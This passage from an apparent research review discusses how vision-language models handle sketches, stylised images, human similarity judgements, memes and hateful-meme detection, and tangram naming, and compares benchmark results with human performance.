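| Count it in a photograph with several kinds | 12.1% | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Find it in a photograph (detailed sketches) | 3.5% | 19.4% | not tested |
| Pick a matching photograph out of 100 | 11% | 65% | not tested |

The researchers kept one collection of human sketches, TU Berlin, out of the training altogether. O3SLM-7B still counted correctly in 30.2% of the more varied photographs when the query came from that collection, compared with 10.5% for LLaVA. It had therefore learned something that carried over to an unfamiliar drawing style, though a style not very far from the ones it had seen. (The next section deals with styles that are missing from training data.)

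Part of the improvement in finding objects was not specific to sketches, because the training also made the model better at finding objects in general. Given a word instead of a drawing, the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 13.4% and O3SLM-13B scored 21.0%. The training also removed most of the drop in score caused by replacing the word with a sketch. With sketches, LLaVA fell to between 2.8% and 4.2%, depending on the collection, while O3SLM-13B scored between 14.6% and 21.3%. It did about as well with the most detailed collection as with words, and a few points worse with the others.

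O3SLM still isn't very good at finding objects, and its score on small ones never reached 3%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was also better than O3SLM-7B at counting objects in the simpler photographs when the query was a QuickDraw sketch (45.9% against 33.0%), even though O3SLM had trained on QuickDraw. The sketch training also made the 13B model somewhat worse than LLaVA on four tests with photographs and no sketches. For example, it scored 76.6 instead of 80.0 on a standard set of questions about images.

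In O3SLM, a sketch of a dog stands for dogs in general. In *Sketch-Omni*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a drawing to pick out a particular object, such as one dog among several. Most of their training pictures were also line drawings that a program had traced from labelled photographs. They ran each photograph and its tracing through the model and trained it to connect words with the same regions in both.

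On hand-sketched scenes, Sketch-Omni reached an F1 of 91.4, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without special sketch training, reached 81.8. A predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one enough. Sketch-Omni led by 8.4 points when the photograph held one object of the sketched category and by 17.2 when it held several, so it was using the drawing's shape as well as its category. It still scored 88.6 without the step that matched words to regions, so most of its lead came from elsewhere, probably from the training data.

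The score of 81.8 shows that a small general model can now use a fairly careful drawing well, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with O3SLM. The model was much weaker on exact outlines. When the sketch was the picture to be searched, Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 fell from 75.3 to 23.0 as the required overlap rose from 0.5 to 0.9, while Sketch-Omni still reached 65.7 at 0.9.

Neither of these projects measured whether training made a model's mistakes or uncertainty more like people's. Both trained the model to identify the labelled object, as SEVA's classifiers had been trained to identify the intended concept. Tracings also keep the proportions of the photograph, unlike a crab drawn in four seconds.

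### One human concept or several

These comparisons assume that people share a reading of a sketch for a model to match. SEVA's participants were English speakers in the United States, so its human ceiling measures how well Americans agree. Those who drew the sketches had also just seen a photograph of the object, which probably made their sketches more alike than a word alone would have.

QuickDraw players are given only a word to draw. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion of their drawings, covering 344 concepts and 236 countries and territories. An image model placed similar drawings close together, and clustering then picked out recurring forms. The median was two forms per concept. Nearly everyone drew doughnuts the same way, but they drew pizza as either a slice or a whole pie, and their phones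 included landlines and several kinds of smartphone.

Different forms of the same concept often looked little alike. A form's closest match belonged to the same concept in only 6.3% of cases. The pizza slice's closest match was the triangle, and the whole pizza ranked 284th among its matches. Any model that learns a concept as a single typical look will have difficulty with this variation.

A median of two also understates how much the drawings varied. For at least half of the concepts, more than three-quarters of the drawings belonged to no cluster, and for "dragon" the figure was almost 99%. Pera and colleagues used a second, looser method to find recurring forms in such cases. Some of the variation is trivial, though. The two kinds of fish differed only in whether they faced left or right, which doesn't make them different concepts of a fish.

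The forms varied by region. When the researchers linked countries that favoured similar forms, they found recognisable groups such as South America, Europe and the English-speaking world. This network resembled one based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, 32% more closely than a network based on the meanings of translated words did.

That last figure is less certain than the regional groups. It comes from the 100 countries with the most drawings, only 51 of which had the required survey data. With the top 50 or top 25 countries, the advantage of sketches was only 3% to 4%. The comparison also put words at a disadvantage because it represented each country by its main language, so the word network couldn't distinguish Australia from the United States, while the sketches could.

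The sample is skewed because 41.3% of the drawings came from the United States and the collection contains only those that the game's neural network recognised. A drawing of a house that the network failed to recognise would have been left out, so the real variety is probably greater.

Pera and colleagues studied what people draw, not what they accept, so their findings don't quite show that there is no human concept to match. Someone who always draws a whole pizza will still recognise a slice, and people in two countries may draw different phones but agree about which things are phones. A model that labels pictures may therefore need one concept with several appearances, while a model that draws them has to choose an appearance, and the right choice depends on whose sketches it should resemble.

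The same data can't show how much recognition varies between countries, since nobody in other countries labelled the drawings. An experiment like SEVA's could test this by having people in several countries name each other's four-second sketches. If people agreed less with those in other countries than with those in their own, models would need to be compared with a separate human ceiling for each group, because an average over all the groups might not represent any of them.

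## Training on stylised images and on human similarity judgements

O3SLM improved on sketches after training on them, but its starting model already contained a CLIP image network, whose training data probably included many drawings from the web. It is hard to tell from a finished model how much those drawings contributed to its performance. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore trained CLIP models from scratch on web images with the drawings removed.

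### Taking the drawings out

Models trained on ImageNet's photographs did much worse on sketches and paintings, while CLIP did unusually well. CLIP's varied training may have given it concepts that carry over to any style, or its training data may simply have included those styles. In earlier work, Mayilvahanan had removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well, but at least 11 million other drawings, paintings and graphics remained in the training data.

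For the new experiment, the researchers removed near-duplicates from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions, which left about 200 million images. One of them labelled 19,000 random images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine texture counted as natural, including grainy old photographs if their texture survived. Images with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, counted as renditions. A picture of a tattoo was ambiguous if it showed a lot of the hand or back.

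The researchers then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set a strict threshold for accepting images, so that 98% of those accepted in a validation set were classified correctly. The classifiers accepted 57 million images as natural and 16 million as renditions, and excluded nearly two-thirds of the collection as too uncertain. The test sets also contained a mix of natural images and renditions, so the researchers cleaned them in the same way. In one collection of paintings, about a tenth of the images they checked were natural.

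The table shows how CLIP models did on the cleaned tests after training on 57 million images each.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| The same, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

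The clearest comparison is between the first two rows. Replacing just under a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions, while lowering accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point. The random sample is harder to interpret because it also contained the ambiguous pictures that filtering had removed. Only about 8% to 14% of that sample were clear renditions, yet it did almost as well as the mixture with 13 million renditions. Either the ambiguous pictures also helped, or renditions beyond the first few million add little.

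More photographs didn't close the gap. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. At every size, the model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate on most of the rendition tests as the model trained on a random sample. They expect the same at larger scales, which seems reasonable, though commercial models train on far more images.

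A shortage of the tested objects in the natural training images is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap. The researchers didn't match the objects in the two kinds of training image, so the renditions may have shown more of the things that appear in the tests. But the natural and rendition tests have largely the same categories, and the model trained only on natural images did well on the natural tests, so it had learned what these objects look like in photographs.

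The model hadn't learned nothing about drawings, either. Its 17.8% is far above chance in tests with hundreds of categories. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs therefore teach a model something that it can use on a drawing, but drawings teach it much more efficiently. (The best mixture is unclear. The paper's text recommends one rendition for every one to three natural images, while the caption of the corresponding graph gives one to three renditions for every natural image. Only equal parts fit both.)

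Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that most of CLIP's apparent robustness to style comes from having trained on those styles. In the SEVA results, CLIP was among the models that came closest to people on sketches, but most of its competitors had trained on ImageNet, where only about 1% of images are renditions, compared with about 14% in LAION. CLIP's advantage may therefore come partly from having seen more drawings, which would not require more human-like concepts.

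A follow-up with controlled training sets, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), found that CLIP needs a variety of styles in training before it can handle a new one. It also found that a model that has seen only some kinds of object in a style can do worse on other objects in that style than a model that has never seen the style. Adding sketches of animals to the training data, for example, may not help a model recognise sketched furniture.

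### The odd one out

Filtering the training data shows where an expectation came from, but it requires training a model from scratch. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) instead took models that were already trained and changed which images the models represent as similar. They measured similarity with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two.

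In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the vision models they tested picked the cat, apparently because they relied on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

The models don't have to answer in words. The researchers calculate a similarity s for each pair of pictures by comparing the model's lists of numbers for them. The odd one out is whichever picture is left over from the most similar pair. For pictures i, j and k, the probability that k is the odd one out is

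P(k) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(j, k))]

Suppose a model gives fox and starfish a similarity of 2, fox and cat 1, and cat and starfish 0 (invented numbers). It would then pick the cat as the odd one out with probability 67%, the starfish with 24% and the fox with 9%. Swapping the first two similarities would make the starfish the most likely choice.

### From human choices to a teacher and its students

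The human choices came from THINGS, an existing collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people. The answers concern only 1,854 pictures, which is a serious weakness for training. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on this dataset, the models overfitted and usually became worse at learning new categories from a single example.

They therefore trained a teacher first. This was SigLIP-So400m, a CLIP-like model from Google, whose weights they left alone. They learned only an adjustment to its output, replacing each picture's list of numbers x with

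x′ = Wx + b

where W is a table of numbers that can make some features count for more and others for less. A penalty kept W from changing the original similarities more than necessary. The training target was a set of probabilities for the three possible answers, which a statistical model had estimated from the human choices, so the teacher also learned where people were likely to disagree. Its agreement with human choices in THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the estimated human ceiling is 66.7%.

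The teacher then judged 10 million new triplets of ImageNet pictures. A program had grouped the pictures by similarity, and each triplet contained two from one group and one from another. The other models, called students, were trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for these triplets. A second penalty kept their weights close to the original ones, to preserve what they had already learned.

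The researchers tested the students on Levels, a dataset of new judgements they collected from 473 people. The table gives the share of triplets on which a model picked the same image as most of the people who saw that triplet. The ranges cover seven students. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a VLM from 2025, had none of this training and was given the three pictures with a written question.

| Pictures in the triplet | Students before | Students after | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One person with the majority of the others |
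|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 61.3% | 61.9% |
| All from one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on triplets of pictures from three different categories, which people have to compare by broad properties such as being alive. One of the original models had placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their colour, texture or background, and training moved the lizards closer to other animals. Training also made the students' uncertainty more like people's. On these triplets, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to between about 0.4 and 0.5.

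In two of the three rows, the students scored above the human figure. Scoring higher against a majority doesn't make them more human than people. The majority used to score the students also included all five people who judged a triplet, while the one used for the human figure included four.

Gemini agreed with the majority about as often as another person would, both on triplets of pictures from three different categories and on triplets with a clear category boundary. It fell noticeably short of the human figure only on pictures from a single category. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe it as especially weak on the three-category triplets, where it does trail the students. The Gemini model they tested is old by late 2026 standards, so current VLMs may need this kind of correction less than the students' gains suggest.

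### How much the human judgements contributed

Part of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. To measure this, the researchers also trained students with the original SigLIP teacher, before any adjustment to human choices. On pictures from three different categories, an ImageNet classifier went from 36% to 56% with the unadjusted teacher and to 68% with the adjusted one, so most of its gain didn't depend on human judgements. A smaller SigLIP model gained less from the unadjusted teacher, going from 47% to 52%, but also reached 68% with the adjusted one.

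The researchers compared the students of the unadjusted and adjusted teachers by looking for pairs of pictures from the same category to which one student gave a much higher similarity than the other. The unadjusted teacher's student gave low similarities to some pairs, such as two pictures of a red panda, perhaps because they differed in colour, pixelation or style, while the adjusted teacher's student gave them high similarities. When 49 people rated 200 such pairs for similarity of content, their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the adjusted teacher's student and −0.12 with those from the unadjusted teacher's student.

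These figures exaggerate the typical difference, because the researchers chose the pairs on which the students disagreed most and told people to ignore superficial visual features. They still suggest that judgements about ordinary photographs can teach a model to give less weight to style.

The benefit on unfamiliar images was uneven. All the student models improved on tests where a category such as "dog" contained different breeds in training and testing. They also gained an average of 5.6 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the average gain was only 1.4 points, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues say their method isn't meant to fix mistakes caused by an artistic style.

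### Larger models

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL on the THINGS judgements, aiming to teach the models a reason for each choice as well as the choice. Earlier research had described the THINGS objects along 66 dimensions, such as how metallic or artificial something is. For each triplet, the researchers removed one dimension at a time to find which one most affected the predicted answer. A language model then wrote a short explanation based on that dimension.

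The trained models agreed with people on 56% to 57% of 453,642 new triplets, more often than the untrained models did, whether those were asked directly or told to think step by step. The trained models' size made almost no difference. Muttenthaler's teacher model had reached 61.7% on the same kind of judgement with only an adjustment to its output, so training a VLM to write out reasons isn't obviously the better way to get human-like choices.

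The participants also didn't give the reasons themselves. A formula inferred what might have mattered, and a language model put it into words. The models improved by 3 to 4 points on MMMU, a general test of questions about images, but they had also trained on 228,000 ordinary examples that the untrained models hadn't received, which may explain the gain. On MMBench, another general test, all three models did worse, the largest by 3.6 points.

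### What each remedy can reach

Adding renditions gives a model examples it was missing, while similarity training changes how it uses features it can already detect. For a drawn crab, the missing examples probably matter more. In a comparison that Muttenthaler and colleagues assembled partly from published results, an ImageNet classifier trained on the teacher's judgements recognised 40.2% of renditions, while a CLIP model of the same design without that training recognised 77.7%. The two models also differ in how much data they were trained on, so style doesn't account for the whole gap, but the gap is consistent with the filtering experiment.

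Both remedies are harder to apply to informal presenting. Adding drawings to the training data works because many drawings on the web have captions that name what is drawn. People who post videos of themselves pointing at on-screen text have little reason to write "presenting" in the caption, so training on more of these videos would make the style familiar without necessarily connecting it to the word. Training on similarity judgements doesn't need captions, and could in principle move the model's representation of the gesture closer to that of a lecture. But the people giving the judgements would have to be thinking about what the person in the picture is doing, and the images in THINGS show single objects.

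In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), participants watched three-second clips of two people interacting, three clips at a time, and picked the odd one out. They were told to focus on what the people were doing. E and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 24,096 of these triplets and report that this brought it closer to human social perception. Nobody seems to have tested whether such training also changes how a vision-language model uses a word like "interacting".

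The instruction in that study matters because two pictures can be alike in one respect and different in another. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) asks five people to pick the odd one out with respect to a named visual aspect, and uses their answers to train a similarity measure that takes the aspect as a text prompt.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, supplied the context as a picture. One triplet shows a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse. A model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, the human answer was the canoe, since the other two pictures contain animals. Letting the context picture change how much each feature counts raised agreement with the human answers by up to 15%, and it helped even in models already trained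 with Muttenthaler's method. Several researchers worked on both studies, and the earlier paper had listed the missing context as a limitation.

The way this study collected human answers makes the gain look more impressive than it is. Participants saw a central picture, such as the deer, surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers then built each triplet from those two and one of the pictures left over, so participants never judged the triplets themselves. The "odd one out" is the picture they didn't choose as similar to the central one. A model that can't see the central picture was bound to struggle, because participants were asked about similarity to that picture. Always picking the image least like the central picture would be a more demanding baseline.

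These experiments don't involve communication, even when they include a context picture. The rendition tests have one correct name for each picture, and the similarity tests have no names. When people talk, they choose a word that will let a particular listener pick out the right thing, based on what else is in view and what they have already said to each other. A model could recognise every sketch of a crab and group pictures exactly as people do, and still fail to predict when "the crab" is a good name for an abstract shape.

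## Memes and the knowledge they assume

People who share a meme expect viewers to supply much of its meaning. The point may depend on who is in the picture, what a community normally uses that picture to say, and how the caption changes it. A description can therefore be accurate about everything visible and still miss the point. *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes* (2025) gives the example of a meme that a literal caption might describe as "colored trashcans". The meme compares video game teammates to rubbish bins because they play badly despite their fancy outfits.

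The same meme can also mean different things in different places. *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a meme about the difference between "stack" and "heap", which programmers read as technical terms and other people read as ordinary words for piles.

The climate codebook only required a model to recognise that an image was a meme. A model asked to explain a meme can fail because it lacks a fact it needs, or because it has the fact but expects the wrong kind of meaning. These failures can produce similar answers, but they need different remedies.

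### An explanation in four parts

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MemeBench*, tried to identify what explanations of memes leave out. They collected 768 Chinese memes from the video platform Bilibili and 485 English ones from Reddit and the meme site ImgFlip. Half of the 1,253 memes concern anime, comics or games. The memes refer to 2,072 characters, works and other entities, and 87% of these appear in only one meme, so information about a few famous characters doesn't help a model much.

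A bilingual annotator wrote an explanation of each meme, and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned it into a checklist of about 12 items. The items fall into four parts: visual clues (V), identities (I), background knowledge (K) and reasoning (R). A model's explanation scores 1 on a part if it meets every item there and 0 otherwise, and

success = V × I × K × R

so a single missed item makes the whole explanation a failure. The table shows what the four parts require for one of the Chinese memes.

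| Part | What the explanation has to cover |
|---|---|
| Visual clues | A bearded man in an ancient Chinese hat and a modern suit holds a golden statuette. The caption reads "Zhuge Liang after returning from Zhou Yu's funeral" |
| Identities | Zhuge Liang, from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, and an Oscar |
| Background knowledge | Zhuge Liang wept bitterly at Zhou Yu's funeral, and people now joke that he was acting |
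| Reasoning | His grief was so convincing a performance that it deserves the award for best actor |

One model described a meme as showing an ancient official holding an Oscar statuette. It passed the visual part, but it interpreted the scene as political scheming and failed the other three parts. The caption names Zhuge Liang, so failure to recognize his face can't fully explain the model's mistake.

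The checklists sometimes include knowledge that a viewer doesn't need. In an English meme, the Avengers announce that the villain Thanos has wiped out half of all life, and a puppet representing plants glances awkwardly aside. The joke is that the films ignored what happened to plants. The annotation includes the name of the puppet picture and its usual meaning online, but the puppet's sideways glance probably makes the joke clear enough without them.

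### What 26 models covered

The prompt asked for all four parts, including proper names and whatever an outsider would need to know, so when the models left these out, it wasn't because they hadn't been asked. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of memes on which they passed each part. For comparison, two bilingual people familiar with online memes explained a sample of 150.

| | Visual | Identities | Knowledge | Reasoning | Success |
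|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (150 memes) | 97.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5 | 58.7 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 37.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 18.8 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

All 26 models covered visible content better than background knowledge. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, and ranged from 14.6 to 29.0 across all models. LLaVA-OneVision had the smallest gap, but only because it rarely described the picture fully. People had a gap of 7 points, so about a third of Gemini's gap may come from the knowledge items being harder for everyone.

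The size of the gap also depends on the judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored every explanation, and an item counted only if both accepted it. By GPT-5.1's judgments alone, Gemini's gap would be 9.9 points. The joint judgments agreed better with human raters, which favours the larger figure, but the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. (Gemini also wrote the checklists and judged its own answers, though GPT-5.1 ranked it first too.)

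The results on the Chinese memes suggest that the models lack knowledge those memes assume. Gemini succeeded on 76.7% of the English memes and 49.9% of the Chinese ones. Its visual coverage was only 4.9 points lower on the Chinese memes, while its knowledge coverage was 22.2 points lower. Part of the 26.8-point gap in success reflects the choice of topics, because more of the Chinese memes concern anime, comics and games. Among memes on those topics, the gap is 17.8 points.

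When Gemini got the identities and background right, it missed the joke only about 3% of the time. But in about 11% of all memes, it explained the joke acceptably without meeting every knowledge item. The knowledge score therefore measures what an explanation mentions, and a model may have used a fact without stating it.

The human figure of 83% comes from people who know these communities, and outsiders can do much worse. In *MemeBridge* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Chinese participants picked the right explanation of American memes from three options 58.8% of the time, compared with 75.4% for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this to a cultural gap, but the participants did no worse on memes that needed cultural knowledge (59.7%) than on the others (54.0%), so missing cultural knowledge is at best part of the explanation for people, too.

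### Looking up the background

If models lack background knowledge, the obvious remedy is to let them look it up. Wang and colleagues built a method for this called Knowledge-Aware Retrieval (KAR), which has four steps:

1. The model extracts the text in the meme, describes its main visual clue, guesses who or what it shows, and suggests web searches.
2. A program compares the text, the clue and the more confident guesses with a database of about 5,000 characters and other cultural entities, and keeps up to five close matches.
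3. It turns the matches into searches for the name, the source and "meme origin", and runs at most five searches in total, including the model's own.
4. The model receives the picture again, together with the search results, and writes its explanation.

The researchers also tested ordinary web search, which differed only in skipping the database. The table's last two columns show how many earlier failures became successes with KAR, and how many earlier successes became failures.

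| Model | Success, no search | Ordinary search | KAR | Change in visual coverage with KAR | Failures repaired | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 60.6% | 63.9% | −2.5 | 26.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9% | 44.1% | 47.8% | −0.4 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 41.6% | 45.3% | −0.2 | 20.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 14.5% | 17.7% | 19.7% | −9.0 | 9.2% | 18.1% |

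KAR raised success by 3.6 to 7.4 points and knowledge coverage by 4.1 to 5.0. It did better than ordinary search with every model, so the choice of searches mattered. With Gemini, it fixed roughly 130 explanations but spoiled nearly 90 others, for a net gain of about 45 memes.

Visual coverage fell in all four models. After inspecting explanations that had got worse, Wang and colleagues suggest that retrieved text displaces what the model would otherwise have said about the picture. This fits Qwen, which lost 9 points, but is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi, because prompting them to reason aloud without search lowered their visual coverage by about 1 point, more than KAR did.

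With the same prompt, Gemini also failed on 10.5% of the memes it had explained successfully with the original prompt, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 16.8%. Each model explained each meme only once per condition, so some of these failures under KAR are probably ordinary variation between answers. Running the original prompt twice would show how many.

Correct, relevant context added to a prompt can still make parts of an answer worse, and an average score doesn't show this. Anyone who adds background or a longer definition should also check the items the model previously got right. It might help to have the model describe the picture before it sees any search results and keep that description, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

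Search also depends on the first guess. *MemeMind* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was given a three-panel meme and guessed from facial resemblance that two of the panels showed the actors Tom Welling and Andy Lau. Image searches contradicted both guesses, but the model then searched for general phrases about superpower memes and never identified either character. After it was instructed to treat names as tentative and to search for unexplained phrases word for word, it found both. It found one of them by searching for "I don't eat beef", a phrase from the image search results that led to a 2016 Chinese film.

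Instructions learned in this way raised Qwen3-VL-235B's average score on the study's non-English memes from 5.68 with a basic search prompt to 9.32 out of 15, without changing the model's weights. So some of what looks like missing knowledge is a wrong first interpretation that misdirects the search.

### When people supply the background

A more direct test is to give the model the background and see whether its explanation improves. Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemeCULT-1K* with 1,000 memes in Bengali, English and Hindi, each with a short note on its cultural context. With the notes, an AI judge's average score for the explanations rose from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5, and human raters also preferred the explanations written with notes.

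Some notes contained much of the answer. In a sample entry, the note states that the meme is about two cricketers making similar mistakes, which is nearly the whole joke. A model could improve its score by rephrasing the note.

Surprisingly many errors remained even with the notes. Annotators sorted two models' errors by main cause. They attributed 63% of Gemma 3 12B's errors on Bengali memes to gaps in cultural knowledge, but the notes corrected only 22% of those. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the notes corrected 33% of the knowledge-gap errors on Bengali memes and 52% of the errors in which it had named the wrong person or thing. These percentages are based on small numbers of memes. Still, either the notes often lacked the necessary fact, or many of the errors weren't due to missing knowledge.

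When a note corrects a model's reading, it is also unclear what the model had been missing. One cartoon, captioned "These days are coming", shows a person in a long-sleeved sweater. Without a note, a model took it for a joke about sweat stains, but with one it correctly explained that the sleeve of an inner shirt bunches up when someone pulls another sleeve over it. The model had presumably come across this fact in training. The note identified the relevant everyday experience, much as Barsalou's students learned from a story what the four items were for.

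An error is most safely attributed to missing knowledge when a model doesn't name an obscure character or episode but succeeds once it has the name. Even then, the model may have known the character but failed to recall it.

### Expecting a hidden meaning

Some models find more kinds of figurative meaning in memes than people do. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models definitions of six kinds, such as irony, metaphor and exaggeration, and asked which kinds each meme contained. In one collection of political memes, human annotators had found an average of 0.9 kinds per meme. The published precision and recall imply that Gemma 3 27B found about 3.3 with the whole meme, about 2.5 with the words removed from the picture, and about 2.0 with the words alone.

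The whole meme also contains more to interpret, which could explain part of the increase. But on memes that the annotators considered literal, the three largest models did better with only the picture or only the words than with both. The prompt never used the word "meme", so combining a picture with a caption seems to be enough to make the models expect a figurative meaning. The models weren't missing any background fact in these cases, so they are the best evidence here of a wrong category expectation.

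Two people then rated the models' explanations of 90 memes. One meme showed a determined-looking baby with the words "Planning Like A Boss". Gemma 3 12B labelled it sarcastic on the grounds that planning is often chaotic. Qwen2.5-VL 72B also labelled it sarcastic, but described it as not sarcastic in its explanation. The raters accepted some sarcastic readings of memes labelled "not sarcastic", and the annotators of the political memes had agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42), so not every extra meaning the models found was a mistake.

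The raters thought the explanations covered the text well but often misjudged what the person posting the meme had meant. Many of these errors came from misreading the picture. In one meme, water spills before it reaches a glass, as a metaphor for failing to take in information. All eight models recognised a metaphor, but they missed the spill and interpreted the meme as being about absorbing information. In such cases the model needed to interpret the image more accurately, and more background knowledge or a different expectation might not have helped.

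Dipto and colleagues, by contrast, attributed at most 2.2% of errors to misreading the picture. The two studies used different memes. Dipto's annotators could also assign only one cause to each error, so they might have listed a visual mistake that led to a wrong interpretation under another cause.

### Hateful memes

Misreading context matters in practice when a platform uses a model to find hateful memes. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four models from 2024 or earlier on 250 hateful and 250 harmless memes. GPT-4o mini did best, but it found only 51% of the hateful memes and flagged 23% of the harmless ones. With three labelled examples in the prompt, it found about 15 more hateful memes and flagged about 8 more harmless ones.

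The prompt that supposedly had no examples contained one, labeled "non-hateful", to show the answer format. This may have made the models more likely to miss hateful memes.

One hateful meme put the words "family trip in Mexico" on a distressing picture of an immigrant family. Claude 3 Haiku described it as a family trip. Qwen2-7B identified a border patrol agent and people who were probably immigrants, but described the caption as merely humorous or ironic. Qwen's answer included most of the relevant facts, so its error looks more like a wrong expectation about how such jokes are used than a lack of knowledge. Claude's answer doesn't show whether the model misread the picture, lacked the background knowledge or failed to connect the two.

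Models can also label harmless memes as hateful. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku both flagged one that contained the word "Jewish" and wrongly described its language as derogatory or offensive. The word itself seems to have triggered the label, and extra facts about the meme might not have changed it.

A model can label a meme correctly without understanding it. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its explanation cited a neutral part of the meme's format as the problem and left out the phrase that made it hateful. A moderator could not use that explanation to tell the person who posted the meme why it was removed.

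Further training can correct some of these readings. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a model first treated a meme mocking disability as "dark humor" but labelled it hateful after additional training, though this is a single example. But when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on their American memes, its accuracy at labelling emotions fell from 87.1% to 61.1%, probably because it overfitted to a small dataset.

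Newer models still have some of the same difficulties. *FBHM* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 mini flagged harmless counterspeech, meaning replies to hateful messages. These replies often have to mention the group under attack, so a moderation system that reacts to the group's name could remove posts that defend it.

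## Abstract shapes named in different scenes

A tangram, an abstract figure made from seven flat puzzle pieces, has no correct name. One person may see a crab and another a sink, and the surroundings may affect which one comes to mind. *SceneGram* (Junker and Zarrieß, 2025) tested this by showing people and four vision-language models the same shapes beside pictures of different places.

Photographs of ordinary objects are poorly suited to testing how a scene affects naming. Most photographed crabs are on or near a beach, so the object and its setting change together. The name for a sink is also so well established that people would probably still call it a sink if it were in a forest. Tangrams have only weak naming conventions, and a researcher can show the same black shape beside a picture of a bathroom, a picture of a beach or no picture. This is much like Labov's experiment, in which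 people named vessels while imagining food in them, except that here the setting is shown in a picture.

### Where the shapes come from

The shapes come from the KiloGram collection. Ji, Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Abstract Visual Reasoning with Tangram Shapes*, digitised 1,016 tangrams, nearly all from a book of puzzles, and asked people online to complete the sentence "This shape, as a whole, looks like ___". Every shape got at least ten descriptions, and 74 got at least fifty. Junker and Zarrieß used half of those 74.

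To measure how much people's descriptions of a shape vary, Ji and colleagues defined shape naming divergence (SND). For each word in a description, they take the share of the other descriptions that don't contain it. They average these shares over the words of the description and then over all N descriptions:

SND = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/Mⱼ) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

Here Mⱼ is the number of words in description j, and wᵢⱼ is the share for its i-th word. SND is 0 when everybody uses the same words and 1 when no two people have a word in common. With one-word descriptions, SND is the chance that two people picked at random used different words. If seven people say "crab" and the other three each say a different word, SND is 0.53.

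The average SND in KiloGram was 0.91, and people agreed perfectly on only one shape. But SND compares words, not ideas, so it counts "airplane" and "aeroplane" as complete disagreement (people used both for one shape in SceneGram). People's ideas about the shapes therefore vary somewhat less than the average suggests.

### What people saw beside bathrooms and beaches

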